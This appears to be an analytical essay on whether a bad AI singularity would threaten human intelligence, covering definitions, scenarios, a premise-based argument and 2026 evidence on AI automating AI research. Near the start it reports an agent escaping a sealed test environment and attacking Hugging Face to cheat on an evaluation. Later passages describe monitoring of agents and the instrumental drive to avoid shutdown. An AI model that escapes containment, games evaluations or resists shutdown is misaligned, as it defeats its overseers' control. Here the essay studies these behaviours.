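# Would a non-benign AI singularity threaten human intelligence, and under what conditions?

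## What the claim says and which premises it needs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) outgrows human ability so fast, or so far, that people can no longer predict or steer events. Most writing about it is about whether, how, and when machines could become that capable. A separate question is whether a singularity that went badly would also threaten human intelligence, meaning both the thinking abilities of individual people and the knowledge that people hold and renew together.

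In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote much the same on X, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an evaluation. Altman, who had predicted a gradual and gentle singularity in a 2025 essay, expected its outcome to be "hugely positive".

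Others denied that anything of the kind had happened. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that an escape from the test environment would be only part of a singularity, which would also require an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. Jackson saw neither, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, based their argument on how language models work. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Its goals come from outside and have to be fed back in at every step. Riemer and Peter grant that models now help to improve the systems around them by writing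 code and generating training data, but inside a loop that people start. How much this weakens their argument depends on how large the models' share of the work becomes.

Musk made the claim again on 22 November, this time saying that superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

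### What the word means

These people are partly disagreeing about AI and partly using one word for several things. Three texts supply most of the meanings.

The best-known proposed cause of a singularity is an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow.

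In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge turned from the mechanism to its effect on people. He described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge saw the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity, whereas the mathematician John von Neumann, who had earlier spoken of a singularity in human affairs, seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge listed four routes to the singularity. In two of them, machines or networks "wake up". In the other two, people become superhumanly intelligent themselves, through close links with computers or through biology. Either of those last two routes would raise human intelligence, at least for the people who were enhanced.

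In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Between these is what he called the core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's popular definition, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, is closest to the loose sense but adds that the change transforms human life irreversibly.

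On these definitions, Altman and the critics could both be right, because Altman's remark fits the loose sense fairly well, while Jackson, Riemer and Peter deny the core sense. Altman's remark is harder to defend in Vinge's sense. If existing models of the world stop working past a certain point, he can't use them to predict that what follows will be hugely positive, and nobody else can use them to be certain of disaster.

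### Benign and non-benign

A singularity is benign if people survive it, flourish afterwards and keep a real say over their lives. It is non-benign if any of these conditions fails, whether or not any AI system is hostile.

The distinction is as old as the idea. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often drop this condition, which makes the passage read as a promise. James Barrat complained about this in a piece published by Gizmodo. Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation with a full stop just before the condition.

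Good was both hopeful and worried in the same few pages. He opened by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. He then valued it, half in jest, at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which someone had estimated at 100,000 million pounds or more. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become "redundant". Redundant people could still be alive, so this is an early statement of a worry different from extinction.

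Vinge thought Good had recognized the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. On that view, Good's proviso cannot be met.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, draws the distinction most clearly. It sketches five deliberately extreme futures and assigns them no probabilities.

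| World | What AI becomes | How people fare |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls, or AI costs too much to be worth using in many fields | Modest effects, good and bad |
| Futurama | A revolution on the scale of the industrial one; AI remains a tool | Much better off on the whole |
| AI-Dystopia | As in Futurama | Mass surveillance, job losses, a tiny rich elite, and no human subordinates left to refuse an order |
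| Singularia | AI improves itself without needing human data, hardware or energy, and acts on goals of its own | AIs treat people as benevolent gods would, and provide abundance |
| Paperclipalypse | As in Singularia | Extinction, through hostility or plain indifference |

The Singularia and Paperclipalypse scenarios rest on the same technical assumptions. In both, AI resembles an alien civilisation that does not need people for its own development. They differ only in how the AIs then treat people. Evidence about AI ability therefore cannot show that a singularity would be non-benign without a further claim about how AIs would treat people.

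The name Paperclipalypse comes from the stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction by AI, objected in a comment on the post that the scenario doesn't require a single odd goal. He argued that an AI with thousands of small desires would lead to the same outcome if none of them amounted to people living happily. Barak replied that the post had called the single goal a canonical depiction, not the only one.

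The five worlds do not clearly cover one case that matters for human intelligence, in which people are alive, comfortable and entertained, and AI systems make every important decision. This world looks most like Singularia. But people who depend on the goodwill of godlike AI systems may have no real say over their lives, and if they have none, the singularity was not benign. Another reader of the post thought the list also lacked a world that changes quickly into a complex mixture of good and bad, about which people would disagree.

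On Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which will resolve in 2050, 245 forecasters gave a 29.9% chance to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia and 18.3% to Singularia. Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds in which AI stays a tool and no singularity takes place, together get more than half, and about a quarter is left for everything besides these three.

These numbers deserve little weight. The two leading worlds share their technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak point out that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Forecasters also couldn't be rewarded for correctly predicting Paperclipalypse, because they wouldn't survive it.

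### Four ways to threaten human intelligence

"A threat to human intelligence" can mean at least four things:

- **Death.** People die, and their minds die with them.
- **Displacement.** People go on thinking, perhaps as well as ever, but what they think no longer decides what happens.
- **Individual decline.** People become worse at thinking, because they stop practising or never learn in the first place.
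- **Decline of shared knowledge.** People stop renewing what they know in common, and it runs down.

Individual decline and the decline of shared knowledge are both forms of degradation, in which human ability or knowledge gets worse. Displacement involves no such loss. If a parliament's votes change nothing, its members are displaced, even if they are all brilliant. A population that has forgotten how to do long division is slightly degraded, but it isn't displaced if it still controls its government.

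Concern about displacement goes back at least to 1951, when the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes the passage. Chalmers mentions a milder form, in which people lose only a reason to think, because the intelligence explosion around them makes certain intellectual endeavours seem pointless.

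Vinge suggested that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility. In the future he sketched, larger minds would still have uses for components of roughly human ability. Some of these might be very human-like, but with a one-sided dedication that people in 1993 would have treated as a mental illness. None of them need be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to a human being. Whether this future is death or degradation depends on whether those minds count as continuations of ours.

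Keeping the four apart is useful because evidence for one is often no evidence for another. An experiment in which students remember less after writing with a chatbot is relevant to individual decline, but not to whether a ministry could one day run without officials. Similarly, an AI system that resists being switched off is relevant to death and displacement, but not to whether people's memory is declining.

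It also shows that part of the claim is true by definition. If people do not survive a singularity, neither does human intelligence. If they survive without a real say over their lives, they are displaced. But a singularity can also be non-benign because people do not flourish, and miserable people can still think well and preserve their knowledge. So a non-benign singularity does not automatically degrade human thought, and showing that it would requires a further argument about skills and knowledge.

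The usual benchmark for how bad the loss would have to be comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity. A risk is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if it annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently reduce what it could become. For humanity, that outcome is called an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

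Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not be human. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, made this explicit in answers quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, saying that "humanity" in this context does not mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Taken literally, the definition allows a future in which every human has died and the AI systems that replaced them go on to achieve great things. Such a future might involve no existential catastrophe, even though human intelligence would have ended.

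The mismatch runs in the other direction as well. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes:

- *Bangs*: intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
- *Crunches*: human life continues, but humankind never develops into what Bostrom calls posthumanity.
- *Shrieks*: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it realises only a very narrow band of what would be possible and desirable.
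- *Whimpers*: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Bostrom would class a world in which people stayed exactly as intelligent as they are now, forever, as a crunch, because his concern was with potential and he gave no special importance to keeping human minds as they are. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind as a bang, although the superintelligence presumably survives, comes from Earth and is intelligent. This classification works only if the machine does not count as intelligent life.

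*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, rejects the benchmark for a different reason. It objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since mass suffering on a planetary scale falls short of it if humanity eventually recovers. The objection has some force here. A century in which hardly anyone could follow a difficult argument would be dreadful, but it would count as endurable on Bostrom's scale. Calling it a threat to human intelligence is ordinary English, but that is a weaker claim than calling it an existential catastrophe, and it needs less support.

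### The argument in premises

Chalmers gave a good reason for writing speculative arguments out in steps: opponents can then see just what they need to deny, and what denying it would cost them. The strong form of the claim, on which a non-benign singularity would be an existential catastrophe for human intelligence, needs something like this:

1. AI outgrows human thought.
2. People, firms and governments use it at such a scale that most decisions pass through it.
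3. At least one of three harms follows: (a) AI systems pursue goals that leave no place for people; (b) institutions stop needing human thought; (c) human skill and knowledge decay.
4. The loss is permanent.
5. Nothing gained makes up for it.

Therefore human intelligence suffers a permanent loss for which nothing compensates.

Riemer and Peter object to premise 1 on conceptual grounds, denying that "surpass" means anything here. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, and on their account there is no single scale for comparing the two. Chalmers had already conceded that the argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that intelligence is a real property that can be compared between systems. The larger argument doesn't need a single scale. It needs AI to be better than people, or cheaper at a similar standard, in the kinds of work that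 determine what happens: research, planning, persuasion, administration, and war. An AI that met this condition would satisfy premise 1 even if it failed at simple tasks outside those kinds of work.

The three harms depend on the first two premises to very different degrees. An AI system whose goals leave no place for people must be very capable to do harm (premise 1), but it may not need wide adoption (premise 2) if it can gain power by other means. Decay of skill (harm (c)) needs a great deal of use but hardly any superiority, because people can forget how to do things that a mediocre machine does for them, so it could happen in Futurama. Institutions that no longer need human thought seem to require both high capability and wide adoption. The argument is therefore closer to three related arguments, and refuting one does not refute the other two.

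That structure also affects how likely the conclusion is. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the five premises a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold. The conclusion then has a probability of about 33%. But premise 3 requires only one of three harms. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 66%. They are surely not independent, because an institution that stops needing human thought also stops training people to think, so the true figure could be much lower. Whether people find the overall claim obvious or absurd tends to depend on whether they focus on premise 3 or on the length of the chain.

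Many versions of the claim fall short on premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 could all be true if AI systems ran the world's power grids for two generations, engineers forgot how to run them by hand, and their grandchildren then relearned it from manuals and old equipment. But the loss would be temporary, so the conclusion would be false. Bostrom likewise counted stifling eras such as the "dark ages" as endurable, even if they covered the whole world, provided that they passed. Extinction automatically meets premise 4, but anyone who relies on displacement or decay has to explain what would stop people from taking back control of decisions or relearning lost skills.

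If premise 5 fails, the conclusion fails too, even when the loss is permanent. Suppose people permanently lost the ability to do some kinds of reasoning unaided, but gained a much better grasp of nearly everything through Vinge's close links with computers. Few would call that a catastrophe. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* fits this point because it refers to the loss of potential for "desirable future development". People could lose an ability without losing that potential if desirable development didn't depend on the ability.

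Unlike the other four premises, premise 5 is largely a judgment of value, and it depends heavily on who gains. Chalmers wrote that the wholesale replacement of people by nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad from our own point of view, but that there is a case for calling it good from a neutral one if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Isaac Grosof, a reader of Aaronson and Barak's post, went further and cared only whether future beings of some kind would lead interesting and joyous lives. Someone with that view can accept premises 1 to 4 in full and see no catastrophe. For those who think that human minds matter as human minds, even impressive replacements would not make up for the loss, because the people replaced would not share in the gain.

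No single text appears to state this whole argument, and the five premises are reconstructed from several literatures. Work on the intelligence explosion supplies premise 1, and work on existential risk supplies harm (a) and the requirement of permanence. The rest comes from studies of institutions, skills and shared knowledge, which usually don't mention a singularity. The scenario closest to a decline in human ability in Bostrom's 2002 list is a slow genetic drift, which he dismissed because he expected other developments to overtake it.

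*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) probably comes closest to this argument. They begin with Good and Bostrom, describe a superintelligence that manages the planet's resources without regard for whether people exist, and then say the real risk is "our progressive surrender of critical thinking". They present both dangers, but not as steps in one argument, and the second could happen without the first. Writers have mostly defended one step at a time, so someone who objects to one step may accept the others.

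## Whether AI can outgrow human thought, and at what scale

An intelligence explosion, which Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, depends on how hard each further improvement is. Better machines do research faster, but each round of improvement may also need more research. If the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, each round takes longer than the last, and AI overtakes people slowly or not at all.

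### The feedback loop

The version of the loop that could run fastest involves only software, because a company can change its software in days, while a chip factory or a power station takes years to build. It works like this:

1. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and tuning the training process.
2. The research produces better software, which gets more work, or better work, out of the same computers.
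3. Those computers can then do more research than before, and the loop starts again.

Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers together, rather than a single program that rewrites itself, provided that the gains from one cycle help to produce the next. Riemer and Peter are right that a model's weights stay the same while it runs, but that doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement, because the model's work can still help make the next model's weights better.

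A model can rewrite itself without starting a loop of self-improvement. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors let a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

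A simple model shows what decides the outcome. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much research the available computers can do with it. Let *C* be all the research input so far. Suppose that

*S* is proportional to *C*^*r*, and research input per month is proportional to *S*.

The exponent *r* is the return to research. To double *S*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Research also becomes twice as fast with each doubling of *S*, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

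If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.71 | 1 | 1.35 |
| First three doublings, in months | 6, 4.2, 3 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 |
| Time to ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Just under 20 months | 5 years | Almost 27 years |
| Long run | Infinite after about 20 months | Steady exponential growth | Ever slower growth, with no ceiling |

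Improvements become harder to find in all three columns. Even at *r* = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the machines do research twice as fast, so each doubling takes less time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about research in general: progress can speed up in calendar time while each further improvement takes more work. Even at *r* = 0.7, where there is no explosion, software improves a thousandfold within a working lifetime. AI could outgrow human thought that way too, but people would have decades to react.

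### What would stop an explosion

Growth in the *r* = 2 case must stop at some point, because nothing real becomes infinite. The eleventh doubling would take less than six days and the sixteenth about one day, which is too short to train and test a large model. The loop would probably run short of something else before then.

One limit is computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If AI researchers need experiments as much as human researchers do, a million of them would have to wait for the same machines. Some improvements also help only in very large training runs. If the number of computers stayed fixed, more improvements of that kind would eventually make no difference.

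Data could also run short. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from better training data, and some ways of improving data, such as filtering out bad text, work only once.

Finally, some parts of the software have little room for improvement. If a low-level program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI might quickly perfect the parts it can improve and then have to wait for progress on the others. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt".

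In the simple model, each of these limits makes *r* fall as software improves, or weakens the link between better software and faster research. So the total improvement depends largely on how many fast doublings happen before these limits slow progress. Three doublings would make software eight times better, and ten would make it about a thousand times better.

Forecasts of the pace vary accordingly. The essay *The AI explosion might never happen* summarises researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

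### Thorstad's and Walsh's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI could come close to human intelligence. He objects to the claim that its intelligence would then keep growing faster until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary and argues that showing it to be possible is not enough. Fast growth often ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026.

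Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem, not from whoever works on it.

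That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out an explosion, since the simple model already includes it. His chip figures imply a high return to research. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. Dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of about 5. If transistors had done chip research in proportion to their number, progress in chips would have exploded despite the falling productivity.

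Transistors do no research, but Thorstad has a separate objection that covers this gap. Transistor counts grew about 33 million times in fifty years, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced linear gains at best. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than the quantities engineers can increase, explosive growth in intelligence would require impossibly fast growth in those quantities.

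A defender of the loop can answer that it doesn't need each AI researcher to become more intelligent, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many copies. It is uncertain how much the extra copies would help, since they may duplicate one another's work. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more loss and repetition as companies add agents and computing power, and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

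Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks would slow the loop. If a process has ten equal parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole is only ten times faster. Physical limits also apply, since the best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. These points are hard to rebut in general, but they don't establish when the slowdown would come. A tenfold speed-up of AI research before the last bottleneck prevented further gains would be enormous.

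Thorstad is most convincing against the two philosophers who had defended the intelligence explosion at length. Chalmers had argued that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing the large difference between what Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad answers that this is one observation, from a time when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom had assumed that improvement becomes easier as a machine becomes more intelligent. In the simple model, this is more extreme than *r* = 2, because each doubling would take half as long as the last. Bostrom supported his assumption with Moore's law, supposing that the effort behind it had been roughly constant, but that effort had increased eighteenfold.

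Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure of AI performance that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate now comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later, and that its doubling time fell from seven months to roughly four. But task length is not obviously a measure of intelligence. Companies also rapidly added staff and computers during this period, so the trend does not show how much AI could contribute to its own progress without them.

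Eight years before Thorstad, the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised similar doubts in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), which gives six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. First, speed is not intelligence, so a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Second, human intelligence is not obviously a threshold beyond which growth takes off. Third, a system can be good at a task without being good at improving itself. Fourth, returns may diminish. If each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve forever without ever becoming twice as intelligent. Fifth, intelligence itself may have limits. Sixth, some problems are too hard for any computer, however fast.

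Of Walsh's arguments, the one about self-improvement has held up worst. He observed that better speech recognition had done nothing to improve the learning algorithms behind it, which was true in 2016. By 2026 AI systems were writing and optimising the code that trains other AI systems. His argument that some problems are too hard to solve remains true, but it applies to people as well, and a machine could far outgrow human thought without solving them. Walsh expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth.

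### Measurements of AI doing AI research

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from the companies that build the systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index of how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released after its June paper. OpenAI reported on its own research agents on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

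| What the company measured | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote (Anthropic) | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, not their value |
| How much Claude speeds up a small training program (Anthropic) | About 3 times in May 2025; about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how slow the starting code is |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads (Mint) | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August | The company rates its own work |
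| Success on tasks that take a person four to eight hours (Infobae) | 13% in March 2026; 35% in October | Researchers may now delegate different tasks |

For the index, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, meaning AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and over 90% of the work was at this level or above. None was at level 5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution without anyone's help.

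Claims about productivity are weaker. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower. Some of its safety judgments have rested on even less evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers.

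In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Researchers measured how much the agents could close the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

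Another experiment tested judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what to do next. A model that could see how each session ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 64% as evidence for acceleration. That figure looks less impressive given that the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time when Anthropic checked 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well.

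Ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with OpenAI's November report, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that the human lead would last.

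Anthropic argues that people's lead in choosing problems may matter less than it seems, because breakthroughs are years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work. That is a good argument for faster progress, but choosing problems and checking results would still take human time. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

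### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Faster research is not yet an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and computers stayed the same. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is *r* in the simple model;
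- how strongly research effort responds to better AI;
- how strongly AI ability responds to better software.

The simple model assumes that the last two multiply to exactly 1, so that doubling the level of software doubles the speed of research. Their actual product may be lower, because AI does only part of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and find a response of about 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If productivity quadrupled over that range, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain was about 9% per point. Multiplying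 *r*, the response and this gain gives about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

This conclusion is fragile. They also list a 2026 estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But staff probably overestimated their productivity, and research inputs may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes. In a METR note (2026), two of the same authors wrote that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

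In November METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic, after 11 weeks with confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* gives the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles over the next year.

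*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives three reasons for caution: Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from the public version, and was about to sell shares on the stock market. These are good reasons to want an independent repeat. But even if the figure is right, it is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because it describes a move to a faster pace, and an explosion would require the pace to keep rising.

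*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveyed published research and found systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but found no reliably accelerating improvement. In a 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (hardware and software combined) would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

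An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI improves most easily at work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and the loop requires little else. Machines could become superhuman at optimising other machines while their planning, persuasion and administration improved at an ordinary pace. That would not satisfy premise 1, which concerns the kinds of work that determine what happens in the world. But the gap might not last, because a system very good at AI research might discover how to make models learn those other skills.

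### Scale without an explosion

The quantity of AI can also matter. Human experts take decades to train, and nobody can duplicate them. Once a company has trained a capable model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, day and night.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of the agents' work for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people, who therefore directly reviewed only a tiny fraction of what the agents did.

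At OpenAI, the average researcher's agents did 5.7 working days' worth of work per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, this would have cost about $2,400 a day for each researcher. Outside the laboratories, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that one product, Claude Code, accounts for 2.6 million public code changes a week on GitHub, the main website for sharing software, or 4.5% of the total.

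Anthropic expects major changes even if AI ability stays at its mid-2026 level, and gives an example from computer security. Within weeks, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, so defenders now struggle to repair flaws fast enough rather than to find them. Everyday use could also bring major changes without further progress. If a billion people put their questions to a few similar chatbots, those chatbots could influence what people learn and practise without being more intelligent than a good teacher.

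But AI can be widely available without people depending on it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the obstacles to deployment are structural and that faster model development does not remove them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Premise 2, that most decisions pass through AI, looks fairly close to true inside a few AI companies and far from true almost everywhere else.

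### Which later premises need an explosion

The harms in premise 3, and the permanence in premise 4, differ in how much they depend on the speed of progress:

| Later premise | Explosive growth | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| AI goals leave no place for people | Helpful to the argument, but not strictly necessary | Unnecessary if AI can gain power in other ways |
| Institutions stop needing human thought | Unnecessary, if AI becomes good and cheap enough | Necessary |
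| Individual skill decays | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Shared knowledge decays | Unnecessary | Necessary, especially among people who would otherwise renew it |
| The loss is permanent | Unnecessary, but it leaves less time to correct mistakes | Depends on which harm caused the loss |

Thorstad's case therefore bears mainly on harmful AI goals. In the best-known argument for that danger, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, one system becomes so capable so quickly that nobody can compete with it. Thorstad argues that slower progress would make three claims harder to defend. The first is that a single system would come to dominate, even though rivals and governments would have time to respond. The second is that systems without overwhelming abilities could destroy humanity or permanently limit its potential. He thinks even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do either. The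 third is that people should act now against a danger expected only in the distant future, even though later generations will know more about the technology.

None of these difficulties would prevent people from losing skills, and slower progress might even make the loss worse. Anthropic describes a future, which it considers unlikely, in which progress stalls and current systems spread through the economy. People could then spend decades building their schools and workplaces around machines that did much of their thinking, without anything dramatic enough to make them reconsider.

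## AI systems whose goals leave no place for people

Whether an AI that surpassed human intelligence would harm people depends on its goals. The best-known argument for expecting harm combines two claims. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second, *instrumental convergence*, is that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with nearly all final goals. If both are true, a very capable system could have a final goal that has nothing to do with people and still have reasons to take the resources they live on and to stop them from interfering.

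In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini trace both claims to a 2012 paper by Bostrom, and instrumental convergence also to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. They note that the argument assumes the AI makes and carries out plans to achieve some outcome, but not that it is conscious or has humanlike beliefs and desires.

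### Intelligence without good aims

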